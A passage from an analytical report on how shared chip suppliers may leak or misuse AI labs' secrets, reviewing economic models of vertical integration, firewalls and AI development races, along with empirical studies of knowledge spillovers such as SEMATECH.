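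Now suppose the outside lab is the only one to succeed. If it uses Google's chips, Google copies the idea and the lab earns 20. The copied idea is worth 20 to Google, so Google would pay up to 20 to win the lab's business, making its best offer worth 40 to the lab. A safe supplier would let the lab earn the full 100, so it can charge almost 60 and still beat Google's offer. This cuts the lab's expected return from 30 to 15, so the lab abandons any research project that costs between 15 and 30.

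The lab buys from the safe supplier in this example, so Google never copies anything. *Vertical Integration, Information and Foreclosure* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2011) emphasizes that punishing misuse would not solve the problem, because none occurs. Google still benefits because its competitor does less research. Consumers are worse off in this version of the model because they are less likely to get either company's discovery.

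The hold-up problem arises only if copying reduces the two customers' combined profit, which falls from 100 to 40 in the example. If copying raised their combined profit, the merged supplier could fully compensate the outside customer for the leak, and that customer would invest as before.

Chip suppliers usually own a small part of a lab rather than all of it. Allain and colleagues found that a partial stake can make the problem worse than full ownership does. If the supplier in the example owned only 10% of the competing lab, copying would be worth 2 to it rather than 20. It would still copy if nothing stopped it, but would offer a much smaller discount to make up for the copying. The safe supplier could then charge almost 78, and the outside lab's expected return would fall to 10.5.

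This result depends on misuse costing the supplier almost nothing. A supplier that expected lawsuits and lost orders to cost it 5 would misuse a secret to gain 20, but not to gain 2. Small stakes are therefore probably less dangerous than the basic model implies, if the supplier thinks it might be caught. The model predicts no hold-up problem when a customer owns part of its supplier without controlling it. In this respect, OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares is less worrying for other labs than Amazon's shares in Anthropic.

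*Vertical integration as a source of hold-up: an experiment* (Allain, Chambolle and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people played the game and behaved roughly as the theory predicts, with mergers creating hold-up problems. Mergers also led to more departures from the theory, which the researchers attribute to limits on people's reasoning and to their concern for how others fared.

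Anthropic buys enormous amounts of computing power from Google and Amazon, both of which compete with it, although the simplest version of the model predicts that it would buy from an independent supplier. Three explanations are consistent with these purchases. The first, from Allain and colleagues, is that a supplier with a sufficiently better or cheaper product can keep a customer it competes with despite the risk of misuse. Anthropic may also think that this risk is low, or keep its most valuable research out of its conversations with suppliers.

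### How companies protect themselves

A supplier that makes a lot of money from outside customers may decide that competing with them isn't worth it. General Motors said it spun off its parts maker, Delphi, in 1999 partly because other carmakers were reluctant to rely on a supplier that GM owned. Nvidia has a similar reason to limit how much its Nemotron models compete with those of the AI labs that buy its chips.

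The outside customer can also merge with the remaining supplier, which in the two-customer model cancels the effect of the first merger. Not every customer can do this when there are more customers than suppliers. After two mergers, any remaining customers have to choose between two suppliers that both belong to competitors. Small labs are more likely to end up in this position than large ones, which can pay for chips of their own.

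A lab that designs a chip itself needs to share less with outsiders. *Vertical Integration, Secrecy, and High-Tech Industries* (Barrera and Waldman, 2019) models a firm that can either buy a customized part or make it in-house. An outside supplier needs to understand the firm's technology to make the part, and might breach its contract by passing this knowledge to a rival. The paper shows that the firm will sometimes make the part itself even if this costs more. As an example of the risk, it cites a 2001 lawsuit in which DaimlerChrysler alleged that the company that made its Jeep grilles had passed the design to General Motors.

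Keeping a secret from one supplier is worth less to a firm that has already told another. Barrera and Waldman found that making one customized part in-house increases the benefit of making others in-house, because a leak through the supplier of any part gives the secret away. If Anthropic designs its own chip but continues to explain its future models to Amazon, Google and Nvidia, designing in-house will protect its secrets much less.

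### Firewalls can help or reduce innovation

A perfect firewall would remove the fear of misuse, so outside customers would invest as if the supplier were independent. It would also stop knowledge from spreading, which can be a loss.

*Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow* (Milliou, 2004) models two firms that sell competing products and do research to lower their costs. One of them also owns the supplier that both rely on, and learns about the other's research through it. This increases the owner's innovation, output and profits and reduces the other firm's. Milliou found that blocking this flow with a firewall lowers total welfare unless a lot of information would spill over, the products are close substitutes and research is very costly.

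Frontier AI seems to meet at least two of these conditions, since many customers can switch between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and research is very expensive. The amount of useful research that spills over through chip suppliers is unknown, so Milliou's model does not settle whether a firewall at Google or Amazon would help innovation overall.

Allain and colleagues are more favorable to firewalls because they assume that the outside customer can switch to another supplier. The merged firm then learns nothing from the outsider, so it loses nothing under a firewall. In Milliou's model, the outsider has no other supplier, and its competitor receives and uses its research. A lab tied to one supplier by a long contract and specialized software is closer to Milliou's case, while a lab that can move its work between several kinds of chip is closer to that of Allain and colleagues.

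Even in the 2011 model of Allain and colleagues, a firewall can slightly reduce the chance that anyone makes a discovery. In the extreme case, the merged supplier would certainly copy and competition would wipe out all profit from a shared discovery, so without a firewall only the merged firm does research. At one fairly low research cost, that firm succeeds 67% of the time, while with a firewall both firms do research and the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If research costs twice as much, the firewall raises the chance of a discovery from 33% to 44%. Consumers gain from the firewall at both costs, because in this model they benefit only when both firms succeed and compete on price.

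A firewall can also raise prices. According to Allain and colleagues, Hughes and Kao (2001) modeled a merged supplier that has to offer outside customers a lower price to make up for learning their secrets. With a firewall, the supplier no longer has to offer that discount, so it charges more.

Companies won't always build a firewall voluntarily, even where it would help. An independent supplier wants a reputation for discretion, but a supplier that has merged with a customer may prefer a reputation for leaking, because that reputation discourages the customer's competitors from investing. Allain and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators require firewalls when they approve a merger, as US regulators did with PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, even if the supplier already has one.

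Promises to pay compensation are a partial substitute. In the 2015 model, a supplier misuses a secret if its gain exceeds the compensation it would owe multiplied by the chance of being caught. With a 10% chance of detection and damages of $500 million, a supplier is deterred only if it stands to gain less than $50 million. Courts often limit damages to the customer's actual loss, so a lab can't always make up for a low chance of detection by writing a larger penalty into the contract.

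### When labs share too little or too much

So far this section has considered only commercial benefits and harms. When safety-relevant research spreads, the effects on everyone else also matter. The example below uses illustrative numbers, not estimates.

A lab gains B from better hardware if it explains an idea to a chip supplier, and loses L if a rival then learns the idea, which happens with probability p. It expects to gain B − pL, so it shares when B exceeds pL. With B = 20 and L = 100, it shares only if p is below 0.2.

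Let E be the effect on everyone else if the idea reaches the rival. E includes the rival's gain, the benefits to its users and any change in the risk to the public. The expected effect on society is B − pL + pE. A lab that cares only about its own profit ignores pE.

Suppose the idea is a method for making models more honest, and that E is 150 because the rival's models would become safer too. If p is 0.3, the lab expects to lose 10 by sharing, so it keeps the method secret, even though everyone else would gain 45 on average and the total benefit would be 35. Because E is larger than L, society would gain from sharing this method however likely it was to leak.

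Now suppose the idea makes models more capable. The rival gains 70 and its users gain 50, but the faster race leaves less time for safety work and does harm worth 180, so E is −60. If p is 0.15, the lab expects to gain 5, so it shares. Everyone else loses 9 on average, which makes the expected net loss 4. The lab should share this idea only if p is below 0.125, but it shares whenever p is below 0.2, so it shares too much when p is between the two.

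Adding a firewall that reduces p to 0.1 gives the following results.

| Method | Chance of a leak | Expected gain for the lab | Expected effect on others | Total | Does the lab share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.30 | −10 | +45 | +35 | No |
| Safety | 0.18 | +2 | +27 | +29 | Yes |
| Safety, with firewall | 0.10 | +10 | +15 | +25 | Yes |
| Capability | 0.15 | +5 | −9 | −4 | Yes |
| Capability, with firewall | 0.10 | +10 | −6 | +4 | Yes |

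The firewall makes the capability method worth sharing. Its effect on the safety method depends on what the lab would otherwise have done. If the chance of a leak was 0.3, the lab would have stayed silent without the firewall and shares with it, so society gains 25 instead of nothing. If the chance was 0.18, the lab would have shared anyway, and the firewall lowers society's gain from 29 to 25 by keeping a useful safety method from the rival. A lab could avoid this loss by publishing the method or by exempting safety findings from the firewall.

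The conclusion about capability research depends heavily on how harmful a faster race is. If the harm were 60 rather than 180, E would be +60, and labs would share too little capability research as well. Economists usually take this view, since they see the spread of useful knowledge as mostly a benefit. People who worry about an AI race think the harm is large enough to reverse this conclusion, and judging whether they are right requires models of the race itself.

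Labs also often don't know which kind of idea they have, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. Reports of hardware faults are easier to judge because L is small. If L were 10 instead of 100, the lab in the example would share even if a leak were certain.

### Do the results apply to research ideas?

A skeptic could object that most of these models are about demand forecasts and manufacturing costs, which have little in common with a new way to train an AI system. A forecast is a single number that a competitor can use immediately but that is worthless a year later, while a research idea may take months to reproduce but stay valuable for years.

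The objection is largely right about the models of Li and of Anand and Goyal. A supplier's prices or a lab's orders may let a rival infer that the lab expects to need more computing power, but the rival could hardly use them to reconstruct an alignment method. These models apply best to competitively sensitive information such as how much capacity a lab is buying and when it will arrive.

A chip's design can reveal part of a lab's secret. If a supplier adds fast hardware for an operation that few published models use, every customer who reads the specifications can guess that some lab has found a use for it. A rival still has to discover what the use is, but knowing that an approach is worth trying often saves researchers a lot of time.

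The objection is much weaker against the models of Allain and colleagues, which are about innovations. Allain and colleagues assume that a company needs its supplier's help to use an idea and that intellectual property law doesn't protect the idea. Both assumptions are realistic for co-design. Even patents offer limited protection. Barrera and Waldman cite a 1981 survey in which companies said competitors had imitated 60% of their successful patented innovations within four years.

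Allain and colleagues assume that companies invest before they negotiate with suppliers. This fits AI labs less well, because labs often sign contracts years ahead. A contract that fixes the price in advance prevents a supplier from charging more once the lab has made a discovery, but does not stop it from misusing what it learns.

They also assume, in their main results, that copying destroys profit. That is plausible for a better training method but less so for a safety method. If one company's model causes a disaster, customers and regulators may turn against the whole industry, so a lab can benefit when its rivals become safer. Allain and colleagues mention work by Milliou and Petrakis (2010) on the case where imitation increases demand more than it intensifies competition. A merged firm may then choose to give its knowledge to its rival. This incentive may partly explain why AI labs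 publish a good deal of their safety research.

Another reason may be that many people at these labs care about safety for its own sake, which the models leave out. In the example above, the lab refused to share its safety method when the chance of a leak was 0.3 because it expected to lose 10, even though it expected everyone else to gain 45. It would share if it valued other people's gains just over a fifth as much as its own.

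## Models of how shared knowledge changes a race between labs

Whether labs share too much capability research depends on how much harm a faster race does. Models of AI races are attempts to explain where that harm comes from. In them, several labs compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how fast to work or how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same choice.

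A race between labs can change when one lab learns a rival's standing (how far ahead or behind it is) or its methods (how it got there). Learning a rival's standing may change how a lab behaves, but only learning its methods lets the lab build things it couldn't before, which usually brings the two closer together. Leaks through a chip supplier can include either kind of information, since the size of a lab's order is a clue to its standing and a new hardware feature is a clue to its methods.

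### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

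A team's payoff is 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his coauthors looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They solved the model for three settings:

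- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team simply takes every precaution.

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and µ is 2. If neither team knows either capability, both take every precaution and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At that level, its score (capability minus safety level) is 1.2, the most the weaker team can reach by dropping every precaution. If the stronger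 team chose a higher safety level, the weaker team could win by dropping its precautions, and it would be willing to do so because a team with e = 1 considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

When one team is far ahead, the race is safer if the teams know each other's capabilities. If their capabilities are 1.7 and 0.6, the stronger team takes every precaution once it knows how far ahead it is. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.85 and run a 15% risk.

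Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the risk falls in every setting. Between two bitter rivals, it falls faster when each team knows only its own capability than when both capabilities are public. With private knowledge, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams with similar capabilities will also take big risks. Leading AI labs are often similarly capable, so this result is a reason to worry about suppliers revealing where each lab stands.

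The last row of the table is an exception, and there are others. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model so that the team with the higher score doesn't always win. If two teams' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))), where e is the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 95% chance when m = 10.

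Emery-Xu and his coauthors found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when leads are decisive. In the case they plotted, the switch comes when m, the decisiveness of a lead, is about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.3 gives an 86% chance of winning. Below it, cutting corners improves close rivals' chances too little to be worthwhile. The team expects leads to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one than when researchers are searching for an approach that works. If so, news about who is ahead should be more dangerous between labs scaling up similar models than between labs pursuing unproven ideas.

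A wrong guess about a rival's standing can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the US Air Force estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The US quickly built up its own missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fear falling behind take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more at first but built up a risk of loss. Fear of falling behind helped explain the unsafe choices, as did early habits and the opponent's behavior. The experiment varied only the size of the risk, so it doesn't test whether telling people more about their rival makes their choices safer or riskier.

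### Knowing whether a rival is holding back

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so they can't respond to each other's behavior, whereas real labs watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Only once either firm moves ahead of it could a disaster end both firms' profits at any moment.

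In the economists' model, the two firms are "pacing" when both advance exactly as fast as safety does. If the danger is low, the firms won't sustain pacing, because they gain more by racing. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last even when neither firm can see what the other is doing. At levels of danger in between, the firms may race or pace, and they keep pacing because each threatens to speed up if the other does.

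That threat works poorly if firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival deploys them, a year after building them, and safety advances half as fast as a firm racing at full speed. A firm that secretly races for that year gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing is possible only if the delay is below a certain limit.

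That limit can vary widely with the risk of disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit by about 65% and lowers its rival's by about 22%, and that firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If the hazard of disaster is 15% a year once a firm moves ahead of safety, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 14 months. The limit is less than three months at a hazard of 13% and about four and a half years at 20%, so firms that are more afraid of a disaster can tolerate more secrecy.

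Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal progress. The evaluator could tell rivals how capable a lab's unreleased models are without revealing how the lab trained them.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper by the same economists from earlier in the year, finds that more transparency isn't always better. In its model, each firm can stop developing for good, but its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is very long, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither expects the other to learn that it has stopped in time to stop too. But if the firms don't trust each other much, a shorter delay can tempt each to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

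In one example, the danger is extreme and each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If the example's unit of time is a year, the firms can agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average. They always race when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years. When it takes less than seven months, a firm does better by stopping first and relying on the other to follow. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm, even though a large one would help.

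### The case for and against openness about methods

Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that when labs publish their code and scientific findings, more people can use existing techniques at little cost and researchers avoid repeating each other's work. Publication also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Labs also have a selfish reason to publish, since talented researchers like to work where they can build a public reputation.

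Bostrom's main concern was that openness makes a race closer. If every lab has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Suppose the last part of making an advanced system safe takes six months, and a lab can start on it only once the rest of the system is finished. A lab two years ahead can do this work and keep its lead, but a lab two months ahead would lose its lead to a competitor that skips the work. The same applies to precautions that make a system slower or less capable.

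He also thought that openness might give the world less time to prepare. Safety research was already fairly open, so a general move toward openness would speed it up less than it would speed up capability research. And if many labs build on the same code, their systems may all have the same flaw.

Bostrom was much more positive about labs being open about their safety measures and goals. A safety technique helps a rival without necessarily helping it catch up, although the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows that a lab can't always predict which techniques will help a rival catch up.

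The danger of letting a lagging lab catch up may depend on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Sharing methods with it could then add to the danger. But according to Emery-Xu and his coauthors, an earlier version of this work found that when rivals are very hostile, a larger gap means more risk. The lab behind may deploy a dangerous system because it has no other way to compete.

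In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modeled a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries in exchange for the laggard's agreement not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement. When the rewards for leading are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

### What happens if every lab publishes everything

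Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reached a much more favorable conclusion about sharing methods in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). He modeled three labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how much to use for capability research. A lab that moves more slowly therefore knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability.

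In the model, the three labs go faster than is good for them as a group for two reasons. First, a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Second, the labs compete for a commercial prize. A one-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by 2.5. If all three labs arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change, so the effort they put into overtaking each other is wasted for the group.

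Gan measures the pressure to race by asking how much a month of delay has to reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Hazard here means the chance of catastrophe in each month, added up over the takeoff period. For N labs, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a head start and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule set the same pace for all three labs, they would be better off accepting any month that cut it by more than r, or 0.25 points.

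Given these incentives, racing labs in the model spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the contest is removed but the hazard externality remains, the period lasts 55 months and the chance of catastrophe is 12%.

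The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that racing labs would behave as the scenario describes. The model adds the comparison with the common rule, and that comparison is sensitive to these assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. In the original case, a common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the risk only to 47%.

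If every lab publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them, all three work from one shared frontier, and no lab can arrive before the others. The hazard externality also disappears. When labs work separately, a lab that does more research keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the harm. When they share a frontier, its research speeds up all three labs, so it also gets only a third of the benefit. It then weighs benefit and harm in the same proportion as the group would, and the labs slow to the pace a common rule would have set.

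Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this. A lab that delays publication gains a head start, and by his figures a six-month delay would multiply its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Labs may also keep some research private, which restores part of the reward for racing. Finally, foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish, which the model does not account for.

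The result also depends on labs doing much less research in response to publication. If they kept spending 50% of their computing power on research, and the three labs' findings added up without overlap, Gan's formula for arrival dates would put the end of the takeoff period at about 12.5 months, sooner than in the original race. Labs might well keep spending that much, because better models bring in revenue during the takeoff period, and Gan leaves this revenue out of their payoffs.

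In Gan's model, if each month of safety research taught all the labs 25% more, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs speed up because the race is less dangerous, so the chance falls only to 66%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the gain, so the research still helps, but less than a safety researcher might expect. Gan argues that the White House safety accord of September 2026 also leaves the incentive to race in place because it doesn't limit speed.

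### Why the models seem to disagree

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is often cited for the idea that information makes a race more dangerous, while in Gan's model complete publication makes it much safer. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In the first model, teams learn where they stand relative to each other, but their capabilities don't change. In Gan's, labs share their methods, which removes the differences in standing that they would otherwise compete over.

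Armstrong and his coauthors and Fudenberg and Koh both study what happens when rivals learn each other's standing, but they reach different conclusions because their models differ in timing. A team that chooses only once can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival for speeding up, so it can respond to news of a close competitor only by cutting corners. Firms that meet repeatedly can use the same news to enforce restraint. News about standing is therefore most useful to labs that have some understanding with each other about slowing down, and may be harmful to labs that don't.

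Bostrom and Gan both study shared methods but differ mainly in how much the labs share. In Gan's model, labs publish everything immediately, so there is no lead to compete for. Bostrom considered smaller steps toward openness, which would leave labs with some private research and different amounts of computing power. Their leads would be smaller, but they would still have a prize to race for. Bostrom's scenario is closer to how labs behave today.

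### When one supplier learns everything

None of these models includes a company that knows a lot about several labs while each lab learns only a little about the others. Applying them to a shared chip supplier therefore requires inference.

A small leak of methods can be added to Gan's model. Suppose a fraction f of what each lab discovers reaches the other two through their supplier. The reduction in hazard that a lab demands for a month of delay becomes

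[Nr + κ(N − 1)π(1 − f)] / [1 + (N − 1)f]

This formula reduces to Gan's formula for a race when f = 0, and it equals r when f = 1, as under complete publication. If a tenth of each lab's discoveries leak, its value falls from about 8.3 to 6.3 points. Judging by the cases Gan reports, this would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to between 22 and 28 months.

The same kind of leak raises the chance of disaster in *Racing to the Precipice*. If two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities and a leak shrinks the leader's advantage from 0.5 to 0.45, that chance rises from 50% to 55%.

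The two models differ in when labs find out about the leak. In the extended version of Gan's model, labs expect leaks when they decide how much research to do, so they see less point in racing, which may slow the race. In the other model, the leak comes after the teams have built up their capabilities. This makes the race closer, and the leader reacts by taking fewer precautions. Labs often can't tell how much their suppliers give away, so leaks that surprise them may be at least as common as leaks they expect.

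Labs also learn through chip suppliers where their rivals stand in the race, sometimes long before those rivals release a model. If labs had agreed to slow down, this information could help them catch a cheater early. But chip orders are a poor measure of progress, because a lab that doubles its order may simply have more customers. A false alarm could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. Without an agreement, labs in a close race would mostly learn that it is close.

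Gan's favorable result doesn't apply to a supplier that trains its own models and keeps what it learns. Knowledge then flows only from the other labs to the supplier, and those labs still compete with each other. Whether this makes the race more dangerous depends partly on whether the supplier is behind or ahead. If its models are behind, its customers' methods help it catch up and the race gets closer. If it is ahead, its lead grows, which would let it be more careful but would also concentrate power in one company.

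An independent chip supplier knows how many chips each lab has bought, so it could help confirm that a lab had slowed down without revealing the lab's methods, much like the outside evaluator that Fudenberg and Koh propose. But it would have a conflict of interest, because it would probably sell more chips in a faster race.

Suppliers also influence a race through their prices and investments. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by McKay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023), models labs that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, when labs are similar, more expensive computing power improves safety only if performance grows faster than safety as labs scale up. The paper also finds that subsidizing a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes everyone safer, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious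 often makes everyone less safe. Outsiders can't easily judge which case applies to Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, because the lab has shown its research to few people.

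## Statistical studies of how knowledge spreads between competitors

Adding a small leak to Gan's model shows how labs might behave if a tenth of their discoveries reached rivals through a shared supplier, but not whether a tenth is realistic. Economists have used research budgets, surveys and patents to try to measure such flows in other industries. In AI, researchers have mostly measured how quickly rivals catch up, which is easier to observe than what they learned and from whom.

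### Why SEMATECH turned to shared suppliers

The best-studied attempt by rival chipmakers to share research is SEMATECH, a consortium that American companies founded in 1987 while they were losing market share to Japan. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AMD. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the US Defense Department paid nearly half. Each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 technical staff.

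SEMATECH first set out to develop the next generation of manufacturing technology, which meant asking members to share the knowledge they competed on. A chipmaker's costs depend heavily on its yield, the fraction of chips on each silicon wafer that work. A company with a yield of 80% gets a third more working chips per wafer than one with a yield of 60%. Engineers raise yields through many small process adjustments that competitors can copy without anyone noticing. A member that shared its best process knowledge would have given up a cost advantage, while one that held back could still learn from the others.

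*SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) reports that the consortium found its original aims hard to achieve and turned to generic technology and to strengthening the makers of chipmaking equipment. All the members needed good equipment, and they could help a supplier improve a machine without telling each other exactly how they used it. In 1991, about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget went to projects with equipment makers, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

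Working through suppliers made it harder to keep the benefits among members, because equipment makers want to sell to everyone. SEMATECH initially made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any equipment developed with its help. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH suspended the rule in late 1991. Members kept only the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved away from developing advanced processes and toward giving cash to equipment companies.

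### What happened to members' research budgets

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. If it committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to others, their total research spending should have risen. If it let them share results instead of duplicating each other's work, spending should have fallen.

The two economists collected financial data on 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six SEMATECH members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, allowing for each company's usual spending, its age, its spending the year before and industry-wide changes. Membership was associated with a fall in that share of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Taking 1.4 points as typical, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less on research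 than they would have without the consortium, equal to 9% of the industry's research spending. They concluded that the evidence favored sharing.

Their formulas also imply a value, θ, for a dollar of consortium research, measured in dollars of a member's own research. If 14 equal-sized members each contribute 1% of sales and the government matches them, the consortium's budget equals 28% of one member's sales. A member that wants the same total knowledge as before can cut its own research by 28θ% of sales, so after its 1% contribution, its overall spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. A fall of 1.4 points means that θ is about 0.09. Each consortium dollar therefore replaced about nine cents of research at each of the 14 members, or about $1.20 in total.

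Other economists have disputed both the estimate and its interpretation. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The original paper had swapped two sets of results, and an effect it reported as 1.04 points should have been about 0.01. A version that gave larger companies more weight still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. But 12 of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors. When they compared members only with other chipmakers that had broad product ranges, the estimated fall was 1.3 points, with a margin of error wide enough to include a small rise. Adding more companies and five more years of data made the estimates less precise.

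They also argued that lower spending would not prove that sharing was the members' main motive. Companies that plan their research jointly may spend less if little of it would have spilled over anyway. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need to do $60 million of preparatory research before starting their own $50 million projects, each of which would bring in $100 million. Neither company would start alone, because it would have to spend $110 million. If they split the preparatory work, each pays $80 million and both go ahead.

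Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seems to have reduced members' spending somewhat, but they were sure only that most members found it worthwhile, since those members kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996. They also describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices responded to the consortium's technical announcements, which found some evidence that non-members benefited too. Share price responses are closer to a measure of spillovers than research budgets are, although they can't show what the non-members learned.

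American companies formed 575 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1994, according to *Collaborative R&D* in Issues in Science and Technology. Yet by 2003 Flamm and Wang could find only three reasonably rigorous studies of the most prominent one. An exchange between an AI lab and a chip supplier would be even harder to study, because it usually has no membership list or separate budget.

### Suppliers with competing customers

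The clearest evidence that a shared supplier can carry benefits between competitors comes from the clothing industry. In *Local Intermediate Inputs and the Shared Supplier Spillovers of Foreign Direct Investment*, Kee studied a representative sample of garment makers in Bangladesh. When a change in European Union trade policy led some foreign-owned companies there to expand, domestic companies that bought from the same local suppliers also did better. The shared suppliers accounted for about a third of the domestic companies' productivity gains and a quarter of the growth in their range of products.

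Companies with the same supplier often resemble each other in other ways, so they might improve together for unrelated reasons. This study has an advantage over most others because the initial push came from a trade policy made outside Bangladesh. But the domestic companies could have benefited without learning any secrets, because a supplier that grows to serve a demanding customer may offer better materials to all its customers. A chip supplier could help rival labs in the same way.

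Some of a supplier's improvements benefit only the customer that helped bring them about. Mesquita, Anand and Brush (2008), in *Comparing the Resource-Based and Relational Views*, surveyed 253 American companies that supplied parts to makers of farm, construction and industrial equipment. The suppliers reported how often they delivered on time and how quickly they turned over inventory, both for one customer they knew well and for an average customer. The researchers treated the results for the average customer as performance the supplier could offer anyone, and the difference between the two sets of results as performance exclusive to one relationship.

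They then estimated how strongly several kinds of learning and investment were associated with each type of performance. The coefficients below show each association with the other factors in their model held constant.

| What the supplier did | Association with performance for average customers | Association with extra performance for one customer |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in training in general | 0.19 | −0.04 (not significant) |
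| Trained jointly with that customer | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| Invested in equipment and routines for that customer | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Shared information, help and savings with that customer | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.21 |

General training helped suppliers serve all their customers, while tailored equipment and close cooperation mostly benefited one customer. The result for joint training is less certain because the difference between its two coefficients was not statistically significant. The survey also relied on suppliers' own reports and can't establish causation.

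The pattern suggests that, for chips, Anthropic's improvements to Amazon's Neuron software are more likely than the kernels it writes for its own models to help other labs. But Mesquita and colleagues studied whether better performance spreads to other customers, and they say they were not measuring leaks of knowledge to competitors. A supplier could reserve its best service for one lab and still tell another about that lab's plans.

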